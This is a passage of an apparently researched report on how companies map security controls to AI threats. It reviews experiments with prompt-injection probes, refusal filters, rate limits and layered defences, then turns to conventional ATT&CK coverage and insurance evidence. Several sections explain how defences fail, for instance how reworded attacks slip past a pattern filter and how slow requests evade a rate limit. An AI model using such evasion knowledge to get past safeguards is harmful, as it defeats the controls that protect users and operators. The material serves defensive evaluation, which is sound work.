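
Before any changes, the number of techniques rated at the highest feasibility ranged from 19 in KServe to all 54 in Cassava Example, a sample project that scored 0 on every control. Because controls without visible evidence score 0, these results partly reflect how much a project publishes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overstate feasibility for this reason.

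They also tested real changes by adding an automatic list of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and another project, vLLM. In each copy, one technique moved from 1 to 0, and the number of techniques at the highest feasibility stayed the same. The effect was small, but it came from working files, whereas the larger improvements came from changing scores by hand.

The rules always give the same answer for the same scores, but assessors can score the same control differently. Two assessors each scored 15 controls on two projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and came within one point on 29. The published scores give some reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' view that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor found some evidence of a control and the other found none, and a single 0 can send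 a technique to the highest rating. When the evidence remained unclear, the lower score was kept, which is a sensible rule for the shop's map too.

### What agents on the market document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of controls in commercial agents. It covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

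| What the public record shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Isolation in a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Most of these figures meet only the "listed" standard, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test whether the controls worked. By that standard, 23 percent of the agents have a defence against prompt injection. The true share could be higher, since a developer may run a filter without describing it. The index uses "none found" where there was no public information and "none" only for a confirmed absence. The shop's map needs the same distinction between missing evidence and a missing control.

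No public information was available for 135 of 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share missing was 66 percent for business platforms, the type a shop would probably use, and 44 percent for chat agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so their counts can't show whether disclosure has improved.

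The index describes products, but a business may add its own controls, and on business platforms it often has to. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 platforms described options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing. They call the finished agent a joint product, in which the platform provider can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building such agents, shows how hard it can be to fill in the map from a supplier's statements. An outside firm carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but the public record gives neither the method nor the results, so a customer can't mark any particular threat as tested. Breeze also requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. A shop would have to check every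 automatic trigger before marking the approval control as deployed.

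## An experiment on which defence stops which threat

To mark a control as tested, a company has to attack it. Breach-and-attack simulation software automates this by running safe, scripted versions of known attacks on a live system to see which controls respond. SafeBreach, which sells such software, records in its *State of the Breach Report* (2026) whether controls prevented each attack, only detected it or missed it. Controls already in use often fail such tests. In the first half of 2026, the vendor Picus simulated 338 million attacks on its customers' systems, and existing controls scored 69 percent for prevention, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*.

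A single score like that doesn't show which control stopped which attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to find this out for AI systems by attacking four versions of one small system, each with different defences.

### Four targets and 17 probes

The four targets are synthetic endpoints, which are small programs with no language model inside. They accept requests as a chatbot would but send back scripted replies.

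- **No defence:** the target repeats what it receives and can give away its instructions, some planted passwords and its list of tools.
- **Refusal filter only:** it rejects any request that matches one of eight text patterns typical of known attacks.
- **Budget controls only:** it caps the length of replies, accepts only one model name, and allows five requests per second from each internet address.
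- **Full stack:** it has the filter and the budget controls, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes passwords and personal data from text.

Maiorano attacked each target with 17 probes, each a template for one attack, and fixed the list before the first run so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results. The scanner sends each probe to several addresses on the target and records a finding whenever a reply shows that the attack worked, so one probe can produce several findings. The probes cover five categories from OWASP's 2025 list. The table refers to the categories by name because three have different numbers in the 2026 edition.

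| Category | Probes | No defence | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total findings** | **17** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

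Ten repetitions gave identical counts. Scripted targets always answer the same request the same way, so the repetitions don't indicate how much the results would vary with a real model.

The excessive agency row is the easiest to interpret. Neither the filter nor the budget controls changed the six findings. They disappeared only on the target that required a login for its tool list, so the login requirement almost certainly removed them.

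The AI-specific findings fell from 40 to 25, 6 and 0 across the four targets, but these figures do not show the effect of adding defences one at a time, because the filter and the budget controls were first tested on separate targets, neither of which had both. The scanner also ran its older tests for ordinary web attacks, which produced 38 findings on the undefended target and 37 on the full stack. Most of those 37 were false alarms, in which the scanner counted a refusal message as a successful attack. The combined total, which fell from 78 to 37, would not show on its own that every AI-specific finding had gone.

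### False closure

The budget controls do not check whether a reply contains a password, but their rate limit still reduced the findings for sensitive information disclosure on that target from nine to zero. The scanner sent its probes in quick succession from one internet address, and after five requests in a second the target answered the rest with an error. The disclosure probes needed several requests to reach the leak, and the limit blocked them before they did. An attacker who sent the same requests more slowly would have got the passwords.

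This is false closure: a threat looks covered because something interrupted the test, although no control addresses the threat itself.

Maiorano describes the effect mainly for disclosure, but findings for prompt injection and system prompt leakage also fell to zero on the budget-only target, which has no refusal filter. Those probes need only one request each, but some arrived just after a burst of others and met the same error. Before the first run, Maiorano had predicted findings in 12 of the 20 combinations of category and target. The scanner reported findings in nine, and the three predicted combinations without findings were all on the budget-only target.

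If the limit had not interrupted them, these three categories would presumably have produced as many findings as on the undefended target:

12 (prompt injection) + 9 (disclosure) + 3 (system prompt leakage) + 6 (excessive agency) = 30

The budget controls would then have left 30 findings instead of 6. The refusal filter left 25, so false closure was enough to reverse the ranking of the two defences.

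The full stack has the same rate limit, so its zeros are also doubtful. Its zero for disclosure doesn't show that the scrubber works, because the rate limit produces a zero even without the scrubber, and no target had only the scrubber.

On the online shop's map, the request limit fills only the cell for the computing bill. If the limit blocks a fast simulated attack, the shop could wrongly mark the disclosure cells as tested too. Raising the limit later for a busy corporate customer would then reopen the leak while the map still showed the threat as covered, a danger Maiorano also points out. The shop can avoid this mistake by sending test requests slowly and checking its logs to see which control caused each block.

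A test can also make a useful control look worthless, which could lead a company to remove it. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested four layers of defence for a programming tutor whose students try to extract full solutions. The first layer, a pattern filter, blocked 112 of 369 injections on its own, and all four layers together blocked 198. The fourth layer, which detects students who keep trying, added nothing to that total because the test sent only unconnected single questions.

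Many developers measure a control's contribution by switching it off and counting what gets through. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that in 16, each part's contribution was measured by removing or isolating it. They then examined their own gateway, which passes uncertain requests to a classifier and blocks whatever remains unresolved. On 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed either 12 decisions or 674, depending on how the gateway handled the requests the classifier would have judged.

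They also left the classifier in place and forced it to give the same verdict every time. This showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks, so a verdict of "harmless" could only let attacks through. A much stronger classifier barely changed the results. The default rule of blocking unresolved requests had stopped most of the attacks that the classifier was credited with stopping. A company with a similar gateway could mark its classifier as tested even though the default rule stops the attacks.

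### The same filter and new wording

Maiorano's second test used 60 attack templates in the same five categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote five paraphrases of each template while trying to keep its purpose, 300 in total. In an earlier run at full speed, the budget-only and full-stack targets had appeared to block 98 to 100 percent of attacks. This time the requests were slow enough to stay under the rate limit, and the budget controls blocked nothing, while the full stack blocked exactly as much as the refusal filter alone.

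| What the refusal filter blocked | Originals | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| The other three categories | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| **All** | **6 of 60 (10%)** | **5 of 300 (2%)** |

The filter removed every prompt injection finding in the first test. In the second, it let through 80 percent of the prompt injections even before anyone reworded them. At least five of the six prompt injection probes in the first test used tricks that the filter's patterns explicitly cover, so that test mostly checked whether the filter caught attacks it was written to catch. A company could have marked the cell as tested based on the first test alone. Recording who chose the attacks, and whether they had seen the filter's rules, would reveal this weakness.

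Rewording probably weakens the filter, but the size of the drop is uncertain. With only 20 originals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 20 percent figure runs from 8 to 42 percent. The result for system prompt leakage is based on two blocked requests. The paraphrases also come in groups of five from the same template, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 separate attacks would. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they had kept their purpose.

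Maiorano also concludes that budget controls withstand rewording. That is plausible, since a rate limit counts requests whatever they contain. But the budget controls blocked none of the originals, so their blocking rate couldn't fall, and this test can't support the conclusion.

### What the model does by itself

In a fifth target, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the scripted replies behind the full stack. This target blocked the same share of attacks as the filter alone, and Maiorano concluded that the model's safety training added no measurable protection against this set of attacks.

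The scoring makes even that cautious conclusion doubtful. A request counted as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's refusal sentence or one of two error codes. If Gemini refused in different wording, the test could have counted the attack as unblocked. The experiment also had no run without the filter, as Maiorano acknowledges, so it can't show how many attacks the model would refuse by itself.

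Other evidence suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that switches models may therefore change its exposure considerably, even if no cell in its map changes.

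Maiorano's scoring had other problems. An early version counted a polite stock reply as a refusal because, like the refusals, it contained an apology. The scanner's separate detection score, which is based only on status codes, was zero for the refusal-only target because the filter sends its refusals with the status code of an ordinary successful reply. A company that monitors only those codes would not notice that its filter was under attack.

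The experiment has other limits. It is the work of one author with a proprietary scanner, although the targets, probes and results are public. It covers five of OWASP's ten categories, because the scripted targets have no training data, search index or facts to get wrong. Misinformation is one of the five it can't test, so it provides no evidence about controls for the invented refund policy. The percentages apply to one simple filter, so the results are best used to show how coverage tests go wrong.

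### Other filters under other tests

Filters that use language models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the accuracy of these filters on public test prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, scored 91 percent on the public prompts and 34 percent on the new ones. It may have learned patterns specific to the public prompts, or its training data may have included some of them. A supplier's score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a company mapping its own defences to threats.

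The settings of a control can matter as much as the product. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama model as a judge that reads text and decides whether it contains an attack. The judge detected between 11 and 93 percent of indirect injections, depending on which of four wordings was used for its instructions. The most sensitive version also raised false alarms on 18.9 percent of harmless text, compared with 1.4 percent for the least sensitive. Two companies that both record an LLM judge as deployed could therefore have very different protection.

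Short tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a "sandwich" defence, which puts untrusted text between reminders of the instructions. The defence leaked secrets in 0.4 percent of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8 percent over 277. The severity of the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on the study's scale. The paper warns against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds.

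### Two controls on one threat

A company that doubts its filter may add another. Suppose each filter misses 20 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 4 percent of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 20 percent still do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two controls that check the same input:

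share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each control misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If two filters each miss 20 percent, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which is 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5. The share falls below 4 percent when the correlation is negative, and reaches zero if the filters never miss the same attack.

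A company can check whether two filters fail independently without calculating ρ, by running the second filter on the attacks that got past the first. If the second still stops 80 percent of them, the failures are independent. If it stops far fewer, the filters share a weakness, which the coverage figure can't show.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) provide data for such a check in *LLMail-Inject*. In their contest, 839 people tried to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorized message by emailing it hidden instructions. The assistant's defences included a production classifier from Microsoft that reads the text of each email, and TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a language model's internal activity after it reads an email. After the contest, the researchers replayed 25,323 attacks that had triggered the email tool. The predictions in this table follow from the detection rates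 they measured for single defences.

| Pair of defences | Missed by the better one alone | Predicted if failures are independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |

TaskTracker reads the activity of a language model, Phi-3 in one version and Phi-4 in the other. The number of attacks that both versions missed was about two and a half times what it would be if their misses were independent. For the text classifier and the Phi-3 version, the number that both missed was close to what independence would predict.

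This affects which second control is worth buying. Used alone, the text classifier misses 39.6 percent of attacks, while the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker misses 23.9 percent. But when each is paired with the Phi-4 version, the classifier is almost as good, with 7.6 percent of attacks missed compared with 7.3 percent. A company that compared the products one at a time would underestimate the classifier.

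A fourth defence, a language model judge instructed to flag injections, missed only 0.6 percent by itself. Adding the other three reduced that to 0.2 percent, so the judge accounts for most of the combined result. The defences did worse in the live contest. One level used GPT-4o-mini as the assistant and required the unauthorized message to include a confidential figure from another email. Of the teams that tried it, 32 percent eventually beat the judge alone, and 17 percent beat all the defences together.

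### When the whole stack is tested

The formula assumes that both controls receive the same input. In a real stack, one control can change the input to the next, so the company also has to test the assembled system.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, and attacked them individually and together. On 800 attack prompts, two of the safeguards let Vicuna's own response through every time, while a guard model blocked 786. With all seven in place, 2 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 percent for the guard model alone. A coverage map would show seven deployed controls, even though the guard model provided nearly all the protection.

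Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57 percent of attacks, compared with the 47 percent expected from testing each one separately. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Together, the seven safeguards also refused 83 percent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 percent expected from the separate tests. Newer models may behave differently, but comparing combined safeguards with the best single one would suit any company.

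A stack of defences can appear to stop every attack because it has stopped the system from working. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences in 66 configurations on an agent with access to tools.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 80% |
| Content delimiters and a limit on available tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
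| One stack of four defences | 0% | 5% |

The four-defence stack performed best against the attacks, but with it the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. This is another form of false closure, which a company can detect by running ordinary tasks alongside the attacks.

Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 tasks that the four-defence stack didn't complete to interactions between the defences. In one pairing, a defence that marks untrusted text also added its marker to a file number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Preserving information about where the text came from raised the stack's completion rate from 5 to 35 percent, and still no attacks succeeded.

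These tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to the particular defences in front of them generally succeed more often.

### Results from products in use

Products with up-to-date models can resist attacks much better than these experiments suggest. In late 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, and called this a meaningful risk. By 2026, it reported a rate below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 with newer safeguards, in internal tests that combined attack techniques known to be effective. If these rates held in use, 10,000 malicious web pages would produce about 100 successful attacks at the first rate and fewer than 8 at the second.

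The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a further improvement, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent trials, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. All these figures are for whole configurations, so they can help a company choose a product but not decide which of its own controls it could safely drop.

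There is strong evidence that filtering a model's output stops one narrow threat, the leaking of secrets from its instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found that an output filter prevented every such leak across 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, a stack of defences that relied on the model still leaked secrets, although the leaks were less severe. The online shop could use such a filter to protect a password or a passage of its instructions, because software can look for that text in each reply. It could not use the same method to stop an undeserved refund, because the request may look exactly like an honest customer's.

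## What technique coverage has shown in conventional security

Tests can show a company which controls stop which attacks, but not whether companies with more complete maps of controls to threats have fewer incidents. Answering that question takes years of records from many organizations, and conventional security has more of these than AI does. Security teams have scored themselves against ATT&CK for about a decade, and insurers have both their customers' answers to questions about their controls and the claims those customers made. Few such records exist for AI systems.

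### What a covered technique means

The most detailed study of ATT&CK coverage as a measure of security is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., 2024). It examines endpoint detection software, which records what programs do on laptops and servers and raises an alert when the activity matches a rule. Vendors label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect. The researchers copied the rules of three commercial products in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques, and counted a technique as covered if at least one rule was labeled with it.

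| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by high-priority rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column uses the vendors' own scores, which help analysts decide which alerts to read first. Carbon Black scores only severity, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, which use risk. About half of the techniques that Splunk and Elastic cover depend on rules whose alerts a busy analyst may never read. Sigma, a set of rules written by volunteers, covered 79 percent of techniques, but its figure also fell when the researchers left out less critical rules.

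Very different amounts of protection can produce the same coverage count. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, running malicious code through trusted Windows programs, and together they counted as one covered technique. A single Splunk rule was labeled with six techniques, so it could count as covering all six.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, so a company that bought all three would still cover only 72 percent. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions to work out why. For 21 techniques, the known detection methods work poorly, often because they raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers being monitored. Eight take place on other people's platforms, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. These explanations are the researchers' own, but they suggest that leaving a technique uncovered can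 be a sensible choice. A rule that floods analysts with false alarms would raise a product's coverage but make the product worse.

### The same attack under different labels

Virkud and colleagues also looked for rules that named the same malware, software flaw or criminal group. They found 37 such threats in at least two of the commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique labels. The labels matched completely for only one threat.

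Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may detect different ones. But the labels also differed when the rules detected the same act. One Windows command, which an attacker can use to take on another user's permissions, triggers a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it as tampering with access tokens, which Windows uses to decide what a user may do. Splunk labels it as both command-line misuse and changing a system process. Companies with equal protection against this command would therefore fill in different cells.

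Two rules can also share a label and detect different things. "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol" is the technique of sending stolen data out through a different channel from the one an attacker uses to give commands. One Elastic rule with this label looks for email traffic on port 26, an unusual port that one malware family uses. A Splunk rule with the same label looks for someone running nslookup, a tool for finding internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic has a nearly identical nslookup rule but files it under another technique. A buyer who compared the products on this technique alone would see the same mark for both.

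Virkud and colleagues therefore conclude that covering a technique does not consistently mean covering the same real threats. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers read 90 percent coverage as "90% secure". A MITRE staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be good. That's reasonable for an analyst who uses a label to understand one alert, but a coverage percentage is calculated by counting labels, so they need to be consistent.

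VMware, which owned Carbon Black at the time, helped fund the study, though the researchers avoided ranking the products. They compared labels and launched no attacks, so their results can't show whether companies with higher coverage suffer fewer breaches.

### An expert figure of 86 percent

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, publishes a list of 153 recommended safeguards. CIS (2021) announced that, according to its Community Defense Model, they defend against about 86 percent of ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques. Coverage of much the same catalogue can therefore be 25, 55 or 86 percent, depending on whether one counts high-priority rules, all rules or recommended safeguards.

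CIS used Verizon's report on data breaches to choose five major attack types. It then listed the techniques each one involves and identified the safeguards that mitigate or detect them. The most basic set of safeguards, which CIS recommends for every organization, addressed 78 percent of the techniques used in ransomware attacks.

The share of ransomware attacks that would fail could be higher than 78 percent, since blocking one step can stop a whole attack, or much lower, since a safeguard that works only some of the time still counts in full. Real breaches influenced which attack types CIS examined, but experts judged whether a safeguard works.

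CIS also has an interest in the result, since it publishes the safeguards. In its announcement, CIS called secure configuration the most effective safeguard and pointed readers to its own configuration guides. The percentages are also old, because the model uses version 8.2 of ATT&CK, according to CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense*. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* notes that ATT&CK may not include basic measures such as keeping an inventory of computers and software, even though other safeguards depend on them. A company that chose safeguards by the number of techniques they cover could therefore leave its inventory until last.

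A study of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic security, produced an even higher figure. The researchers invented four companies and drew 200 known software flaws at random, 137 of which could affect those companies. They judged that the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 percent of the 137. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object that the study assumed companies install fixes promptly. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and they only ever exploit about 5 percent of them.

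### Questionnaires and claims

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has data on real outcomes. Its clients answer a long questionnaire about their controls, and Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared the answers with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted events that clients reported without an insured loss. For each control, it calculated a ratio that it calls signal strength:

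signal strength = share of companies without the control that had an event ÷ share of companies with the control that had one

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
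| Yearly phishing tests, which send staff fake scam emails | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Companies that didn't enforce secure settings were 5.58 times as likely to have an event, which fits CIS's emphasis on configuration. But only 4 percent of companies were in that group, so a few events could change the ratio a lot, and its direction matters more than the exact figure. In a sample of 1,000 companies, for example, the group would have 40. If 2 percent of the other 960 had an event, four events among the 40 would give a ratio of 5, and two would give 2.5.

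Fixing critical flaws quickly also has a lower ratio than fixing high-severity flaws quickly, which is odd because critical flaws are more serious. Only a quarter of companies aim to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and those companies are probably well run in other ways. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so the ratios don't separate a control's effect from that of everything else such companies do.

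The same doubt applies to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which reports that organizations that regularly rehearse their breach response are 13 percent less likely to have a serious event. Rehearsals mainly help once a breach has begun. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning leads to better security in general, but careful companies may both rehearse more and have better security. The broker also has a commercial reason to publish such findings, since it arranges cyber insurance and advises clients on how to qualify for it. Its data is private, so outsiders can't check it.

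### Companies that add controls after an attack

Companies often buy more security after a breach, which can make controls look harmful. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* showed how simple statistics can produce such spurious results. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found this pattern in Israel, where businesses with more precautions reported more incidents.

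Their data came from a compulsory government survey of 2,020 businesses. It asked which of 20 precautions each business took and whether it had had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used a security directive that the government had issued in 2017, well before the incidents in question. They studied the 993 businesses that knew about it. Those that had fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 precautions, and 42 percent of them reported an incident. The rest averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49 percent reported one. In its simplest form, the method credits the whole difference in incidents to the extra precautions:

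(49 − 42) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ 6 percentage points per extra precaution

The full analysis also adjusts for a business's size, industry and other features that attract attackers. It estimates that taking all six basic precautions lowers the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent for the businesses most at risk. The six include strong passwords, up-to-date software and two-factor login.

This is the best evidence here that having more controls causes fewer incidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For the method to work, implementing the directive must have reduced incidents only through the precautions the survey counted. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant businesses may protect themselves in ways the survey missed. The incidents were self-reported and included failed attempts, and only about one in ten of the businesses that had handled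 an incident said it had caused harm. The study draws no conclusions about individual controls, so it supports having more of them but doesn't help a company choose among them.

A smaller study comes closer to testing a map's score. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) converted evidence about controls in 15 organizations into a score for the likelihood of an incident. Incidents fell by 35 percent on average, but the study had no comparison group. Adding the recommended controls automatically improves the score, so scores would improve as incidents fell even if the formula were no better than ordinary advice. The paper acknowledges this problem.

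### How widely a control runs

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that linked controls to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware incidents and infected devices at real organizations. The best predictors were the size of the organizations' attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, and how quickly they installed security fixes. More broadly, Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organization implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

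Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, shows the difference. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of account compromise by 99 percent. In Marsh McLennan's data, using it in all three situations covered by the questionnaire had a signal strength of only 1.44. Requiring it only for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, which means that companies that did so had slightly more events than those that didn't.

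Incomplete use could explain much of the gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1 percent chance of compromise, and the second proof of identity cuts that chance by 99 percent. If accounts fail independently, the chance that at least one is compromised depends heavily on the last few:

| Accounts that require it | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| None | almost 100% |
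| 950 of 1,000 | 45% |
| All 1,000 | 10% |

A map that marks multi-factor authentication "Yes" would look the same for the second and third rows. Marsh McLennan's later data show a similar pattern for endpoint detection, where each extra 25 percent of computers protected was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that using the software to block attacks lowered the likelihood further. Nearly every organization now has some multi-factor authentication, so whether an organization has it now indicates little about its risk.

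An organization's size can matter more than any of its controls. In one study of web hosting companies that the review covers, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the analysis explained only another 3 percent. A map of controls to threats doesn't include size, which is one more reason it makes a poor forecast.

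Eleven of the 18 studies come from industry, including a claims report from Coalition, a cyber insurer to which Woods and Seymour both have ties. They argue that commercial bias should have favoured products, whereas the evidence favours routine work that any IT team can do, which is somewhat reassuring. But several of the studies scanned organizations from outside, which can find missing fixes and exposed systems but few internal controls, so the ranking may partly reflect what is easy to measure.

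### What carries over to AI systems

Some of this evidence applies directly to AI systems, because agents run on ordinary servers behind ordinary logins. A researcher found OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, an attack-surface problem that can be fixed without any knowledge of AI. Reducing the agent's own attack surface would mean removing tools and data it doesn't need, as when the online shop withholds delivery notes. This extension is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

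What counts as a "covered" technique is also ambiguous for AI, probably more so than in conventional security. A rule about nslookup specifies a program and its options, but a filter for prompt injection has to recognize a purpose in ordinary language, so two filters in the same cell may have very little in common. The lesson about partial deployment also applies to the online shop's input filter, which reads only the chat window.

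The strong record of fast fixes may not carry over to AI. A fix for conventional software usually closes a known flaw for good, but blocking one malicious prompt leaves the model open to reworded versions of it. Woods and Seymour similarly warn that none of the controls in their review would stop fraud that uses faked videos of executives, because it doesn't involve breaking into a network.

The conventional evidence also doesn't help with failures that have no attacker. The Israeli survey excluded accidents, so it can't show how to prevent an AI system from inventing a refund policy. A claims analysis works best when losses at different companies are largely independent, but many companies rent their models from the same few providers. One faulty update could harm thousands of them at once, including those that had mapped their controls to threats well.

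### AI threats and insurance policies

Insurers could eventually use records of AI losses to set prices. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) shows how far they have got by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Here "coverage" means that a policy would pay for a loss, so a threat can be covered even if the company has no control against it.

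Three people coded each of the 1,430 cells from public material. They found a public claim to insure the threat in 243 cells, an exclusion in 91 and an unclear position in 127. The other 969 had no known position. Claims to insure make up 17 percent of all cells, or 53 percent of those where insurers take any position. The 53 percent figure partly reflects the choice of columns, since 14 of the 26 are products sold as AI cover.

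| Threat | Products that publicly claim to insure it |
|---|---|
| Infringement of copyright and other intellectual property | 9 |
| Hallucination | 8 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 8 |
| Model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change | 7 |
| Deepfake fraud | 3 |
| Staff using AI without permission | 0 |

The online shop has no control against invented policies, a form of hallucination, but it could probably find an insurer to cover them. It has a control against requests that run up its computing bill, but most insurance policies are unclear about that threat. For an agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. No insurance product in the study expressly covers that combination.

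The study contains no premiums or paid claims, so it shows which threats insurers say they will accept but gives only weak evidence of how well they can price them. None of the AI products has a published loss history that would show whether its prices are right. Two of the specialist insurers, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling such cover for less than two years. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as insured whenever a product page named it, and they warn that requiring contract wording would give a much lower figure.

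Other insurers are withdrawing from AI cover. One exclusion from the US insurer W. R. Berkley rules out 39 of the 55 threats. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that US state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Existing cover is inconsistent, which makes policies harder for customers to compare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that regulators ask insurers to report their AI cover separately, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance.

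The threats insurers cover also bear little relation to what has gone wrong so far. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers describe seven products as covering model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, but only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer drift because a contract can define and cap the loss. The incident records may also miss drift, since a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news.

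## OWASP's comparison of expert votes with recorded incidents

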